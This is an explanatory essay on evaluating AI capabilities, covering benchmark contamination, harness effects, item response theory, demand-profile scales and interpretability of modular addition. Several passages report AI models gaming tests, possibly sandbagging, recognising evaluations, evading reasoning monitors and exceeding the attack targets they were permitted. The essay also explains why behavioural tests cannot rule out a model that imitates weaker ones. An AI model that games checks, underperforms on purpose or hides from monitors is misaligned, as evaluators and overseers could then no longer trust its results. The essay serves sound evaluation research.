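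METR instead relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which led it to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It also judged that Sol didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the summary before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

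METR has since added to its tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the additions include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should let METR measure longer horizons reliably, but it will still have to decide how to count cheating.

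### Successes that come from memory

A reviewer can often spot cheating by reading what the model did during a run. A model that learned the answer in training is harder to spot, because it may write a correct repair. OpenAI found both this problem and faulty tests when it audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. OpenAI selected them in 2024 after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. For each problem, the model gets a description of an issue and the code from before the fix, but it can't see the tests. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems.

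OpenAI audited 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems: 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details, 18.8% had tests that checked for functions the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. In one case, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the description doesn't mention, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three separate bugs, but the description covers only one.

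The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model had found them difficult. About 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, were found faulty. A model that solved the other 418 and none of these would score 83.6%. A model that scores 80.9% might therefore have very few genuine failures, or it might have more and have passed some of the faulty problems.

If a problem is faulty because its tests require a detail that nobody could work out from the description, a model that passes may already have known that detail. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A skilled programmer who had never seen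 the project could easily have failed the same problem, so passing it is better evidence of exposure to the project than of skill, even if the code works.

To look for exposure more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 had 15 turns to vary its prompts, and another model judged how much specific information each response revealed. Each of the three models could reproduce either the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini reproduced both for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

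OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The audit supports this but doesn't show how large the effect is. OpenAI didn't report how many problems each model could recall, and a model that can recall a repair when prompted might have been able to write one without having seen it. To measure the effect, evaluators would have to compare a model's performance on problems it saw in training with its performance on new, equally hard ones.

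OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement partly because it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure when it questioned models about that suite. No model had reproduced a complete original repair. OpenAI's July audit of the suite put the share of broken tasks at about 30%, but it may have missed some because the engineers and AI agents closely reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, not the other 445.

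Some successes on the suite also need an explanation. The best pass rate, 80.3%, corresponds to about 587 of the 731 tasks. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, leaving at most 482 sound ones, so the model with that score passed at least 105 broken tasks. On about 69 of the broken tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, and even an incomplete repair might pass those. That leaves at least 36 successes on tasks with other faults. The model may have inferred an unwritten requirement from the surrounding code, guessed well or seen the original repair, and each explanation would support a different prediction about its work on a new project.

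OpenAI found that engineers reported tests that check too little in 9.4% of the suite, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents. Fixing the faulty tests would correct the wrong verdicts, but evaluators would still not know whether the model had worked out its correct repairs or remembered them.

### Failures that don't show inability

Suppose the 500 failures in the repair example are all genuine, so none of those programs works. Some of the faults may be too hard for the model. But it may also have refused to work on code that looked like a security risk, reached its token limit, or lacked a tool for searching large programs. It might even have done badly on purpose. A developer who wants to show that the model is too weak to be dangerous can rely only on the failures caused by inability, because a user might remove the other causes.

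A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that gives it information and tools and carries out the actions it chooses. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with the benchmark's neutral harness and 99.9% with a specialised one.

A change of software could remove nearly all of Astra's shortfall on this benchmark, so someone who saw only the lower score might wrongly conclude that the model had reached the limit of its ability. But the higher score describes the model and its harness together, and some researchers cited by Live Science regard such results as products of heavy optimisation. The neutral harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the higher score is more useful to an evaluator who wants to know how much a determined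 user could get a model to do.

Evaluators can reduce failures of this kind before the main test. METR tries a model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a harness that suits it and fixes problems that cause spurious failures. After the main test, METR checks whether the model was allowed enough text. Refusals need a different remedy. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used versions of OpenAI's models without the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

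A verdict from expert graders can also have more than one explanation. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models may lack the judgment for this work, which would fit their weaker results on other open-ended tasks. They may also have known too little about what METR's researchers needed. METR points out that both models and human testers have much less context on its older software tasks than professionals doing equivalent work. Giving the models more background and having the same staff grade the new designs would help distinguish these explanations.

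Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is the hardest cause to rule out. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review helped METR determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading. Both kinds of evidence came from outside the verdicts, and they are useful only if the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing and the developer answers accurately.

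Written reasoning may be becoming less useful for this purpose. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. He also notes that results on some biological tests fell slightly. The drop made him worry about sandbagging, although he says the worry comes more from his general concern than from the scores. A small drop could just as well be chance or a side effect of training, and evaluators can't tell from the scores which of these explanations is right.

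### What each type of evaluation assumes

To treat a model's failure as evidence of inability, evaluators have to make an assumption about the model. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger sets out which assumption each type of evaluation needs. He distinguishes capability evaluations from alignment evaluations, which test when a model would try to do something.

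The simplest evaluations give the model tasks and record its behaviour without training it on those tasks first. Most evaluations work this way, including the 1,000 software repairs. To trust the results, evaluators have to assume that the model isn't choosing answers to mislead them. Hubinger thinks this assumption will fail for advanced models that know when they are being tested. Evaluators can try to make tests look like ordinary use, but he argues that a capable model should be better at spotting the difference than evaluators are at hiding it, because checking whether something is genuine is often easier than producing a convincing imitation.

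Evaluators can instead fine-tune the model first, by training it further on the task they want to test. One way is reinforcement learning, where rewarding successful attempts makes similar behaviour more likely. In the repair example, the model would attempt many repairs and get a reward for each one that passed the test suite. If it had been holding back, the training should remove that tendency. But reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, so the evaluator has to assume that the model isn't preventing every success. Hubinger calls such prevention exploration hacking.

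Human examples of successful work can solve this problem by giving training a starting point. However, evaluators often choose reinforcement learning for tasks that people can check but not do themselves. Hubinger suggests starting with examples of weaker performance, then using reinforcement learning to look for stronger performance. This should work as long as the model can't easily tell which cases people can demonstrate.

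The method also depends more on the classifier. If the test suite passes solutions that cheat, fine-tuning would reward the model for cheating, and the fine-tuned model could have a high pass rate but be little better at repairing software than before.

If people already have good examples, evaluators can avoid exploration. They could randomly divide the 1,000 faults into two groups, train the model on working repairs for one group and test it on the other. The random division makes the training and test cases alike, and training on existing repairs doesn't depend on what the model chooses to attempt. Evaluators must still assume there is no gradient hacking, Hubinger's term for a model influencing how training changes it. He thinks this would require very detailed knowledge of the training process. Except in unusual designs, such as one that lets a model modify its own weights, he would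 trust these evaluations until models were well beyond human ability.

This gives him a good argument that behavioural tests can be enough to assess capabilities. A model fine-tuned directly on repairs is less likely to fail because of an unsuitable prompt, a refusal or an unwillingness to try, so if it still fails, that is much stronger evidence that it can't do them.

The argument has two weaknesses. Too few examples or a poorly chosen training method could leave a model unable to do something it could have learned. And if the pass rate rises after fine-tuning, the model may have learned the skill during the training rather than already having it. That difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the released model can do, though it may not matter to someone assessing what a malicious user could achieve if the user could do the same training.

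Fine-tuning doesn't work in the same way for alignment. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model would stay within its instructions can't train it to do so first, because the training would change the tendency under test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Astra may be much more careful about its permissions, or it may have recognised the test and behaved accordingly. Mowshowitz describes it as highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without showing this in its written reasoning.

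Hubinger proposes a fourth type of alignment evaluation, based on how well people understand the model, but he gives only question marks for its key assumption. In 2023 he thought there was still time to work out that assumption, since models mostly weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if they tried. OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold in cybersecurity makes it harder to rely on models' lack of capability in that field.

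### A lower bound without an upper bound

On Harding and Sharadin's definition, failure under one set of conditions doesn't rule out a capability. The AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the same test, which is some evidence that it is a weaker model, but it might have succeeded with other tools or instructions. According to Engadget, the institute stressed that its results show the models' minimum capabilities, not their upper limits.

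Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that even better elicitation, meaning a more thorough search for the conditions that bring out a capability, can't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities unless the model cooperates. His theory describes models and evaluators by the inputs they can tell apart. Let P_A(s) be what agent A perceives when it receives input s. If P_A(s) = P_A(s′), A can't distinguish the two inputs and has to respond to both in the same way. Agent B is at least as sharp as A if it can distinguish every pair of inputs that A can.

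If a model can't distinguish two inputs that require different answers, it must get at least one of them wrong, and an evaluator who tests both will find out. But a model that can make every distinction the evaluator can is able to ignore any further differences it notices and answer as if it hadn't seen them. Passing every test therefore shows that the model can make at least the distinctions the evaluator can, but not how many more it might make.

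Mahran illustrates this with a judge that reads only the final answer of a worked solution. The answer is a digit from 0 to 9 and the reasoning is either valid or flawed, so there are 20 possible solutions, but the judge can distinguish only ten groups. If one model notices flaws in the reasoning and another doesn't, but both give the same replies, the judge can't tell them apart. A judge that also read the reasoning would let the first model show that it can notice flaws. But if that model didn't cooperate, its failures would look the same as the second model's.

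A better classifier can therefore help evaluators establish a higher minimum for a model's capabilities, but not a maximum. It may even give false confidence to evaluators who treat failures as signs of possible sandbagging. In Mahran's theory, this method flags weak models that aren't sandbagging and misses a model that perfectly presents itself as the evaluator's equal.

The theory simplifies the systems it describes by assuming that a model has no memory between tests and always gives the same response to the same input. It shows that a way to match a weaker model's behaviour exists, but not that a real model could work it out. It also concerns only the ability to distinguish inputs. A model needs this ability to do a task, but having it doesn't guarantee success. Mahran acknowledges that any system able to copy its prompt can distinguish all its inputs, so a language model could meet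 his standard and still be very bad at repairing software.

If two models produce identical outputs on every test anyone could run, no output classifier can tell them apart, even if one is more capable. This is almost true by definition, and it is the part that applies most clearly to the repair example. The practical question is whether real models can imitate weaker ones that closely.

Experiments that Mahran summarises suggest that imitations have often been imperfect. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored full performance. Hofstätter and colleagues found that better prompts were enough to restore performance on multiple-choice questions, but one model needed fine-tuning to show its ability on a programming task. Tice and colleagues added random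 noise to models' weights, which normally makes a model worse. When the models were told to underperform, the noise significantly raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers had set up the underperformance themselves, so they knew there was a capability to recover. An evaluator with a new model doesn't know whether there is one. If neither prompting nor fine-tuning raises the score, the model may have reached its limit, or the methods may have failed.

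Hubinger's argument and Mahran's result are compatible, because Mahran's result covers behavioural tests of an unchanged model, and fine-tuning changes the model. Fine-tuning can therefore expose a capability that no test of the original model would have revealed. But if the fine-tuned model still fails, that failure is also a behavioural result, and the evaluator needs a further reason to treat it as an upper limit on the model's capability. Hubinger's reason is that current models are very unlikely to be able to resist such training. That is more plausible than assuming a model will never game a test, but it is a claim about how models respond to training, and the evaluator can't establish it by making the classifier more accurate.

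## Explaining a capability by varying the task

Evaluators can learn what a model's success depends on without looking inside the model, by changing tasks in controlled ways and recording how the success rate changes. Most of the work is deciding which task features to measure and change. In one large study, researchers used measurements of such features to predict models' success on new tasks fairly well, but their predictions don't establish that those features cause success or failure.

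### Capabilities as dispositions

Harding and Sharadin define a capability as a disposition, a property like fragility that is defined by what would happen under certain conditions. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) take the same view, but they also want evaluators to find out which features of a task matter, and how much.

They write the quantity that evaluators should measure as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v, such as producing a working repair, given π and θ. Here π stands for features of the task and its context, such as the length of the program, and θ stands for properties of the system that evaluators can't observe directly. This differs from the correction formula, where θ was the true success rate. To measure a capability, the evaluator keeps the system fixed, changes π and records how the probability changes.

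Some features of the context are task demands, which make success harder, and others are incentives, which make a model more or less inclined to do something. Voudouris and colleagues call a disposition a capability if it varies with demands and a propensity if it varies with incentives. Nayan and colleagues found that models complied with fewer harmful requests when a prompt mentioned a grader, which is evidence about a propensity. If an evaluator made the programs longer and also made them look more like security risks, they couldn't tell whether a model failed because it was unable to do the task or because it refused.

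Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the problem with an ordinary pass rate by imagining someone who wants to know how hot a cup of tea is but has no theory of temperature. The person dips eight indicators into the tea, including glass tubes of unknown liquids with a mark on each, a piece of chocolate and a hand. Five of the eight respond, as when a liquid passes its mark, the chocolate melts or the hand flinches, so the person concludes that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%.

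The number of indicators the tea sets off partly reflects its temperature, since hotter tea would set off more. But the number also depends on which indicators happened to be available, and swapping the chocolate for something that melts more easily could raise it without warming the tea. Voudouris and colleagues see the same fault in a model's score of 62.5% on MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems. The score doesn't show how the model would do on problems with different properties.

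### Four steps

The evaluator first defines the subject, which could be the model alone or the model with its tools, instructions and safety filters. A fragile glass in a protective box is still fragile, but the box and glass together are harder to break. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 describe different subjects because each score came from a different harness.

Next, the evaluator proposes which task features affect success. Voudouris and colleagues admit nobody yet knows which features make mathematical problems hard for language models. They suggest borrowing first guesses from fields such as cognitive psychology and computer science, then revising them as results come in.

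The evaluator measures the relevant features of each task before testing the model. For software repairs, the evaluator could count the files that a fault spans or ask engineers to rate how vague each bug report is. These measurements have to be independent of the model's results, because if the evaluator called a repair hard on the grounds that the model had failed it, the repair's difficulty could not explain the failure.

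Finally, the evaluator varies the features across the range of interest, repeats the tests and estimates the probability of success at each point. For arithmetic, Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying the number of steps, the number of digits and how much carrying a sum requires. A model might do almost as well on long numbers as on short ones but much worse beyond a certain number of steps. An evaluator who needs a single figure could report the largest number of steps at which the model usually succeeds.

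METR's time horizon already meets part of this standard, because human completion time measures a task's demands independently of the model's results. But a task can take people a long time for many reasons, which may be why GPT-5's results varied so much among tasks of similar length.

### Two models with the same pass rate

Suppose that before the test, the evaluator sorts the 1,000 repairs into four groups of 250, by whether they are short or long and familiar or unfamiliar. A repair is familiar if it resembles a published fix. Model A succeeds on 90% of short repairs and 10% of long ones, whether or not they are familiar. Model B succeeds on 90% of familiar repairs and 10% of unfamiliar ones, whatever their length.

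| Repairs | Successes by model A | Successes by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Short and familiar | 225 of 250 | 225 of 250 |
| Short and unfamiliar | 225 of 250 | 25 of 250 |
| Long and familiar | 25 of 250 | 225 of 250 |
| Long and unfamiliar | 25 of 250 | 25 of 250 |
| All | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |

A perfect classifier gives models A and B the same pass rate, 50%. But on long, familiar repairs, A succeeds 10% of the time and B 90%. With 250 repairs in each group, chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

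At a company where 80% of faults need long repairs and 70% are familiar, A should repair about 26% of them (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%) and B about 66% (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10%), if the faults are otherwise like those in the test. A would be the better choice for a company with short, unusual programs.

Labelling the tasks would not have been enough if all 500 short repairs had been familiar and all 500 long ones unfamiliar. Both models would then have succeeded on 450 of the short repairs and 50 of the long ones, and no analysis of those results could have distinguished the models. Collections of real faults may well have this problem, since a common fault is more likely to have a short, published fix. The evaluator has to find or create short, unfamiliar repairs and long, familiar ones.

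### Difficulty inferred from results

Researchers often estimate difficulty without measuring any features of the tasks. They use item response theory, from educational testing. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives the probability that model j succeeds on task i:

P(success) = exp(θⱼ − bᵢ) / (1 + exp(θⱼ − bᵢ))

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the task's difficulty. The probability of success is one half when the two are equal, and it rises the further ability exceeds difficulty. Researchers estimate the abilities and difficulties by fitting them to a table of which models succeeded on which tasks.

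Voudouris and colleagues object that this is circular if the table is the only evidence. A task gets a high difficulty score because models failed it, so the score can't explain why they failed. Two tasks can also get the same difficulty score for unrelated reasons.

The example of A and B shows how this can mislead. Suppose an evaluator fits the Rasch model to results from many models, half of them like A and half like B. All of them succeed on half the tasks, so all get the same ability, which the evaluator can set to 0. Models like A fail most long familiar repairs, and models like B fail most short unfamiliar ones. On average, the models succeed on half the repairs of each kind, so both kinds get a difficulty of 0. The formula then predicts that A and B will each succeed on 50% of long familiar repairs, but A actually succeeds on 10% and B on 90%.

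The estimates also depend on which models the evaluator includes. If three-quarters of the models were like A, the average success rate on long familiar repairs would be 30% and their estimated difficulty would rise from 0 to about 0.85, even though the repairs were the same. An estimated ability may also largely reflect model size, as Kearns suspected the dominant factor in his data did.

A version of the theory with several abilities per model could separate A from B, but the evaluator would still have to work out what those abilities were. Voudouris and colleagues accept versions that tie difficulty to a theory of the task. For example, working memory psychologists can predict that a list will be harder to recall if the distracting items are the list's own items in a different order. The linear logistic test model builds in such predictions by calculating each question's difficulty from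 its known features. The objection is therefore to inferring difficulty from results alone, not to the S-shaped curve.

### A test of 18 demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues applied this approach to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and tested 15 language models on them. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. José Hernández-Orallo worked on both this study and Voudouris and colleagues' paper.

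The team wrote 18 rubrics for rating a question's demands from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are volume, based on how long a competent person would need to answer, and atypicality, based on how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o assigned the ratings, which together make up a question's demand profile.

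For each demand, the researchers then estimated a model's ability as the level at which it would succeed half the time. They used only questions on which no other demand had a higher level. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test contained many more of the hardest questions, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the estimated ability would stay at 4.3. The estimate therefore avoids the problem in the tea example, where the "temperature" changed with the choice of indicators.

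The profiles also showed what the benchmarks measured. One set of civil service exam questions is supposed to test logical reasoning, but it also makes considerable demands on nearly every other ability, so a low score could have many causes.

The researchers trained a separate predictor for each language model to estimate from a question's demand profile whether the model would answer correctly. They compared this with a predictor based on numerical representations of the question's words and with a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to make the prediction from the question's text. The table gives the probability that each method would assign a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to one it answered incorrectly. Guessing gives 0.5, and the averages give more weight to more accurate models.

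| Questions to predict | Demand profiles | Fine-tuned Llama | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

A model's overall pass rate would score 0.5 on this measure because it assigns every question the same chance of success. Demand profiles therefore helped with what-if questions that evaluators can't answer from a pass rate, and their advantage over the other methods was largest on new benchmarks. The predicted probabilities were also fairly accurate on those benchmarks, with an average error of about four percentage points.

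But the predictions were weaker for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models. The prediction score for o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 answered 84% correctly. More capable models would leave even fewer failures to learn from. The questions also had to have short answers that a language model could check, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work for software repairs. And the researchers got comparable predictions using only six of the dimensions, so the results are weak evidence that each of the 18 rubrics measures something distinct.

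Later researchers have mostly reused or extended the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose small sets of test questions, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses them in work on measuring propensities. *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody has assessed the scales' calibration on highly specialised questions or on inputs that combine text with other media. None of these papers is an independent replication.

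The most substantial criticism is that the scales lack "global norming", according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes several of the original researchers. Each level of ability is supposed to be about ten times rarer among people than the one below, but this was a rule of thumb. Romero and colleagues recalibrated the scales with people's results on educational and cognitive tests, using a language model to extrapolate from the test-takers to the world's population. On the new scales, AI models compared better with people on knowledge than on other abilities.

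This criticism hardly affects the predictions, because the predictor can learn what each level means for each demand separately. It is more serious for the ability estimates, which exclude questions on which another demand has a higher level. That exclusion makes sense only if level 3 for logic is comparable to level 3 for law.

### Demand labels from another classifier

Since GPT-4o assigned the demand labels, an evaluator who uses them is explaining one classifier's verdicts with another classifier's output. Zhou and colleagues checked the labels against human ratings on 900 examples. Three annotators from a group of five rated each example and discussed any on which they differed by two or more levels. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting labels averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, though elsewhere the preprint describes the same figures as correlations, which are a different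 measure. All five annotators co-wrote the study, so outsiders might interpret the rubrics differently.

Studies in education give less reason for confidence. *Baseline Performance of AI Tools in Classifying Cognitive Demand of Mathematical Tasks* (2026) found that AI tools chose the right category 62% of the time on average. Accuracy on individual tasks ranged from 9% to 100%, and the tools favoured the middle categories. In *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025), the best model scored 82.0 on one three-level classification, close to the human score of 84.9, but performance fell with five levels.

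The effect of such errors depends on their pattern. If a labeller mislabelled the length of a random 20% of repairs, model A would appear to succeed on 74% of short repairs and 26% of long ones, instead of 90% and 10%. The evaluator would underestimate the effect of length but would still find it. If the labeller instead mistook 100 of the 250 long familiar repairs for short ones because they looked easy, model B would appear to succeed on 57% of short repairs and 40% of long ones, although length does not affect its success rate.

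GPT-4o was also one of the models under test, so its labels might have reflected which tasks were difficult for GPT-4o in particular. The demand profiles predicted GPT-4o's results better than any other model's. But the fine-tuned Llama, which didn't use the labels, also predicted GPT-4o's results best, so GPT-4o may have been more predictable than the other models.

Evaluators need to check demand labels because of these risks, but the risks don't make the method circular. GPT-4o rated the questions without seeing how the tested models had answered them, and people can check a rating without knowing anything about those models. Some demands don't require a classifier, because a program can count lines or files. Familiarity is much harder to measure, since outside evaluators can rarely search a developer's training data. They can avoid this problem by writing new faults that no model has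 seen.

### Whether a response curve explains anything

A curve that relates success to task demands might only describe a pattern, like Jensen's table of tides. On Woodward's interventionist view, the relation explains the results if changing only the demand would change the chance of success. Voudouris and colleagues likewise argue that evaluators need evidence of a causal relationship but don't need to know the mechanism behind it.

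Whether a curve explains anything therefore depends partly on how the evaluator obtained it. If they only sorted existing repairs by length, the long ones might also have had vaguer reports, which could have caused the failures. To test this, the evaluator has to edit the tasks. They could rewrite the programs in the 250 long familiar repairs so that the faults no longer resembled published ones, while keeping the length and the reports the same. If B's success depends on familiarity, its success rate should fall from 90% to about 10%, while A's should stay at about 10%. They could also move the same faults into short programs, which should raise A's success rate but not B's.

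If both predictions held, the evaluator could explain why B failed on a particular repair by saying that it would probably have succeeded if the fault had resembled a published one. This would explain the failure even if nobody knew how B used the resemblance.

By this standard, Zhou and colleagues' results are better evidence for prediction than for explanation. They say their method allows causal explanation, and that a model with an ability of 2 fails a question with a demand of 4 because the ability is insufficient. But they labelled existing questions without changing the demands one at a time, and two pairs of demands had correlations above 0.8. The method's success on new benchmarks is encouraging, because accidental patterns often disappear when the tasks change, as they did for the predictor based on word representations. It would be more convincing to raise a single demand in otherwise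 identical questions and see whether the success rate fell as predicted.

Even a causal curve may not hold outside the range of the tests. Voudouris and colleagues hope that evaluators can use harmless tasks to estimate how a model would do on tasks too dangerous to test, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. Engineers have well-tested theories of how materials behave under stress, but AI evaluators would first have to find demands that the harmless and dangerous tasks share, and then justify assuming that the curve keeps the same shape on the dangerous ones. A developer could also deceive evaluators. Zhou and colleagues warn that someone could use the public rubrics to choose which questions a capable model should fail, so that its profile looks believably like a weaker model's.

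The curve also doesn't explain why familiarity affects B's performance. The model may look up published fixes online, remember them from training, or have a general skill that works best on common kinds of fault. If tests without internet access and with newly written faults gave mixed results, the evaluator might have to examine the model's internals.

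## Explaining a capability by examining the model's internals

A response curve can show that model B repairs familiar faults far more often than unfamiliar ones, but not how it uses a published fix. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations in a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, the numbers it calculates for each input. They have almost completely explained how some tiny networks do arithmetic, but have only partly explained language models. Evidence from inside a model can also mislead in much the same way as its outputs can.

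### Addition by rotation

The best-understood case is modular addition, in which counting starts again after a fixed number, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, going back to 0 at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

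The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of those right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

By studying the finished network, Nanda and colleagues found that it added numbers by rotating points around a circle, a method that later researchers named the Clock. Let p be the number at which counting starts again, and let w = 2πk/p, where the whole number k sets how far around the circle each step of one goes. The method has three steps:

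1. The network represents the input a as the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and b as (cos wb, sin wb).
2. It combines these into the point for a + b, using two identities from trigonometry:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)) and outputs the answer with the highest score.

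The score is highest when c is the correct sum, because the cosine of zero is 1. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, where 1 is.

With only one circle, a wrong answer could score almost as high as the correct one. If k were 1 and p were 113, the correct answer would score 1 and the number next to it would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

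Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by removing parts of the network's output scores. Removing the part belonging to any one of the five circles significantly raised the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Removing everything except the parts belonging to the five circles lowered the loss by 70%. The circles were therefore necessary and sufficient for the network's performance.

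The researchers also used the explanation to see what had happened during training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network gradually replaced its memorised answers with the rotation method, while its loss on the test pairs barely changed. Test results improved suddenly only later, when training removed the remaining memorised answers. An evaluator with a perfect classifier would have seen little sign of the developing capability. But the researchers found the five circles by studying the finished network, so they couldn't have used the circles as an early warning. They also had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come.

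### Two methods with the same pass rate

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on the same problem with p = 59. Some of the networks used the Clock, but others used a different method, which the researchers called the Pizza.

The Pizza also starts by placing a and b on a circle. Instead of adding their angles, the network takes the midpoint between the two points, which is at

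cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction in the second bracket depends only on the sum, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both equal 1. Their midpoints are on the same line, one near the edge and the other on the opposite side, fairly close to the centre. The lines for the different answers divide the circle into slices, and the network has to identify which slice contains the midpoint.

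It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. This doubles the half-angle w(a + b)/2 to give the full angle w(a + b). The resulting score for an answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. The table shows the score each method would give to the correct answer on a 12-hour clock with one circle.

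| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza fails on 1 + 7 because the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. Their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line, so every answer scores zero. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is odd, but some pairs come close. The networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

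Both methods can reach 100% accuracy, so a perfect classifier would give the networks the same pass rate. Zhong and colleagues told the methods apart in several ways. In one network, the correct answer's score depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. When the researchers kept only one of that network's circles at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

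They also measured how the output scores would change if either input's point moved slightly. The Pizza averages the two points first, so moving either has the same effect. The Clock multiplies the coordinates of one point by those of the other, so the effects usually differ. On a measure that equals 100% when the effects always match in direction, the Pizza network scored 99.4% and a Clock network 33.4%.

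If damage left only one circle, the Pizza network's method would fail on inputs at particular distances from each other, whereas distance would make no difference to the Clock network's method. Experiments confirmed both predictions. With one circle, the Pizza network was right on only 32.8% of all input pairs.

Some of this evidence came from outputs. One network's scores for all possible answers showed that it was less confident when the numbers were far apart, though right-or-wrong verdicts would not have shown this. The researchers still had to study the circles inside the network to explain the pattern.

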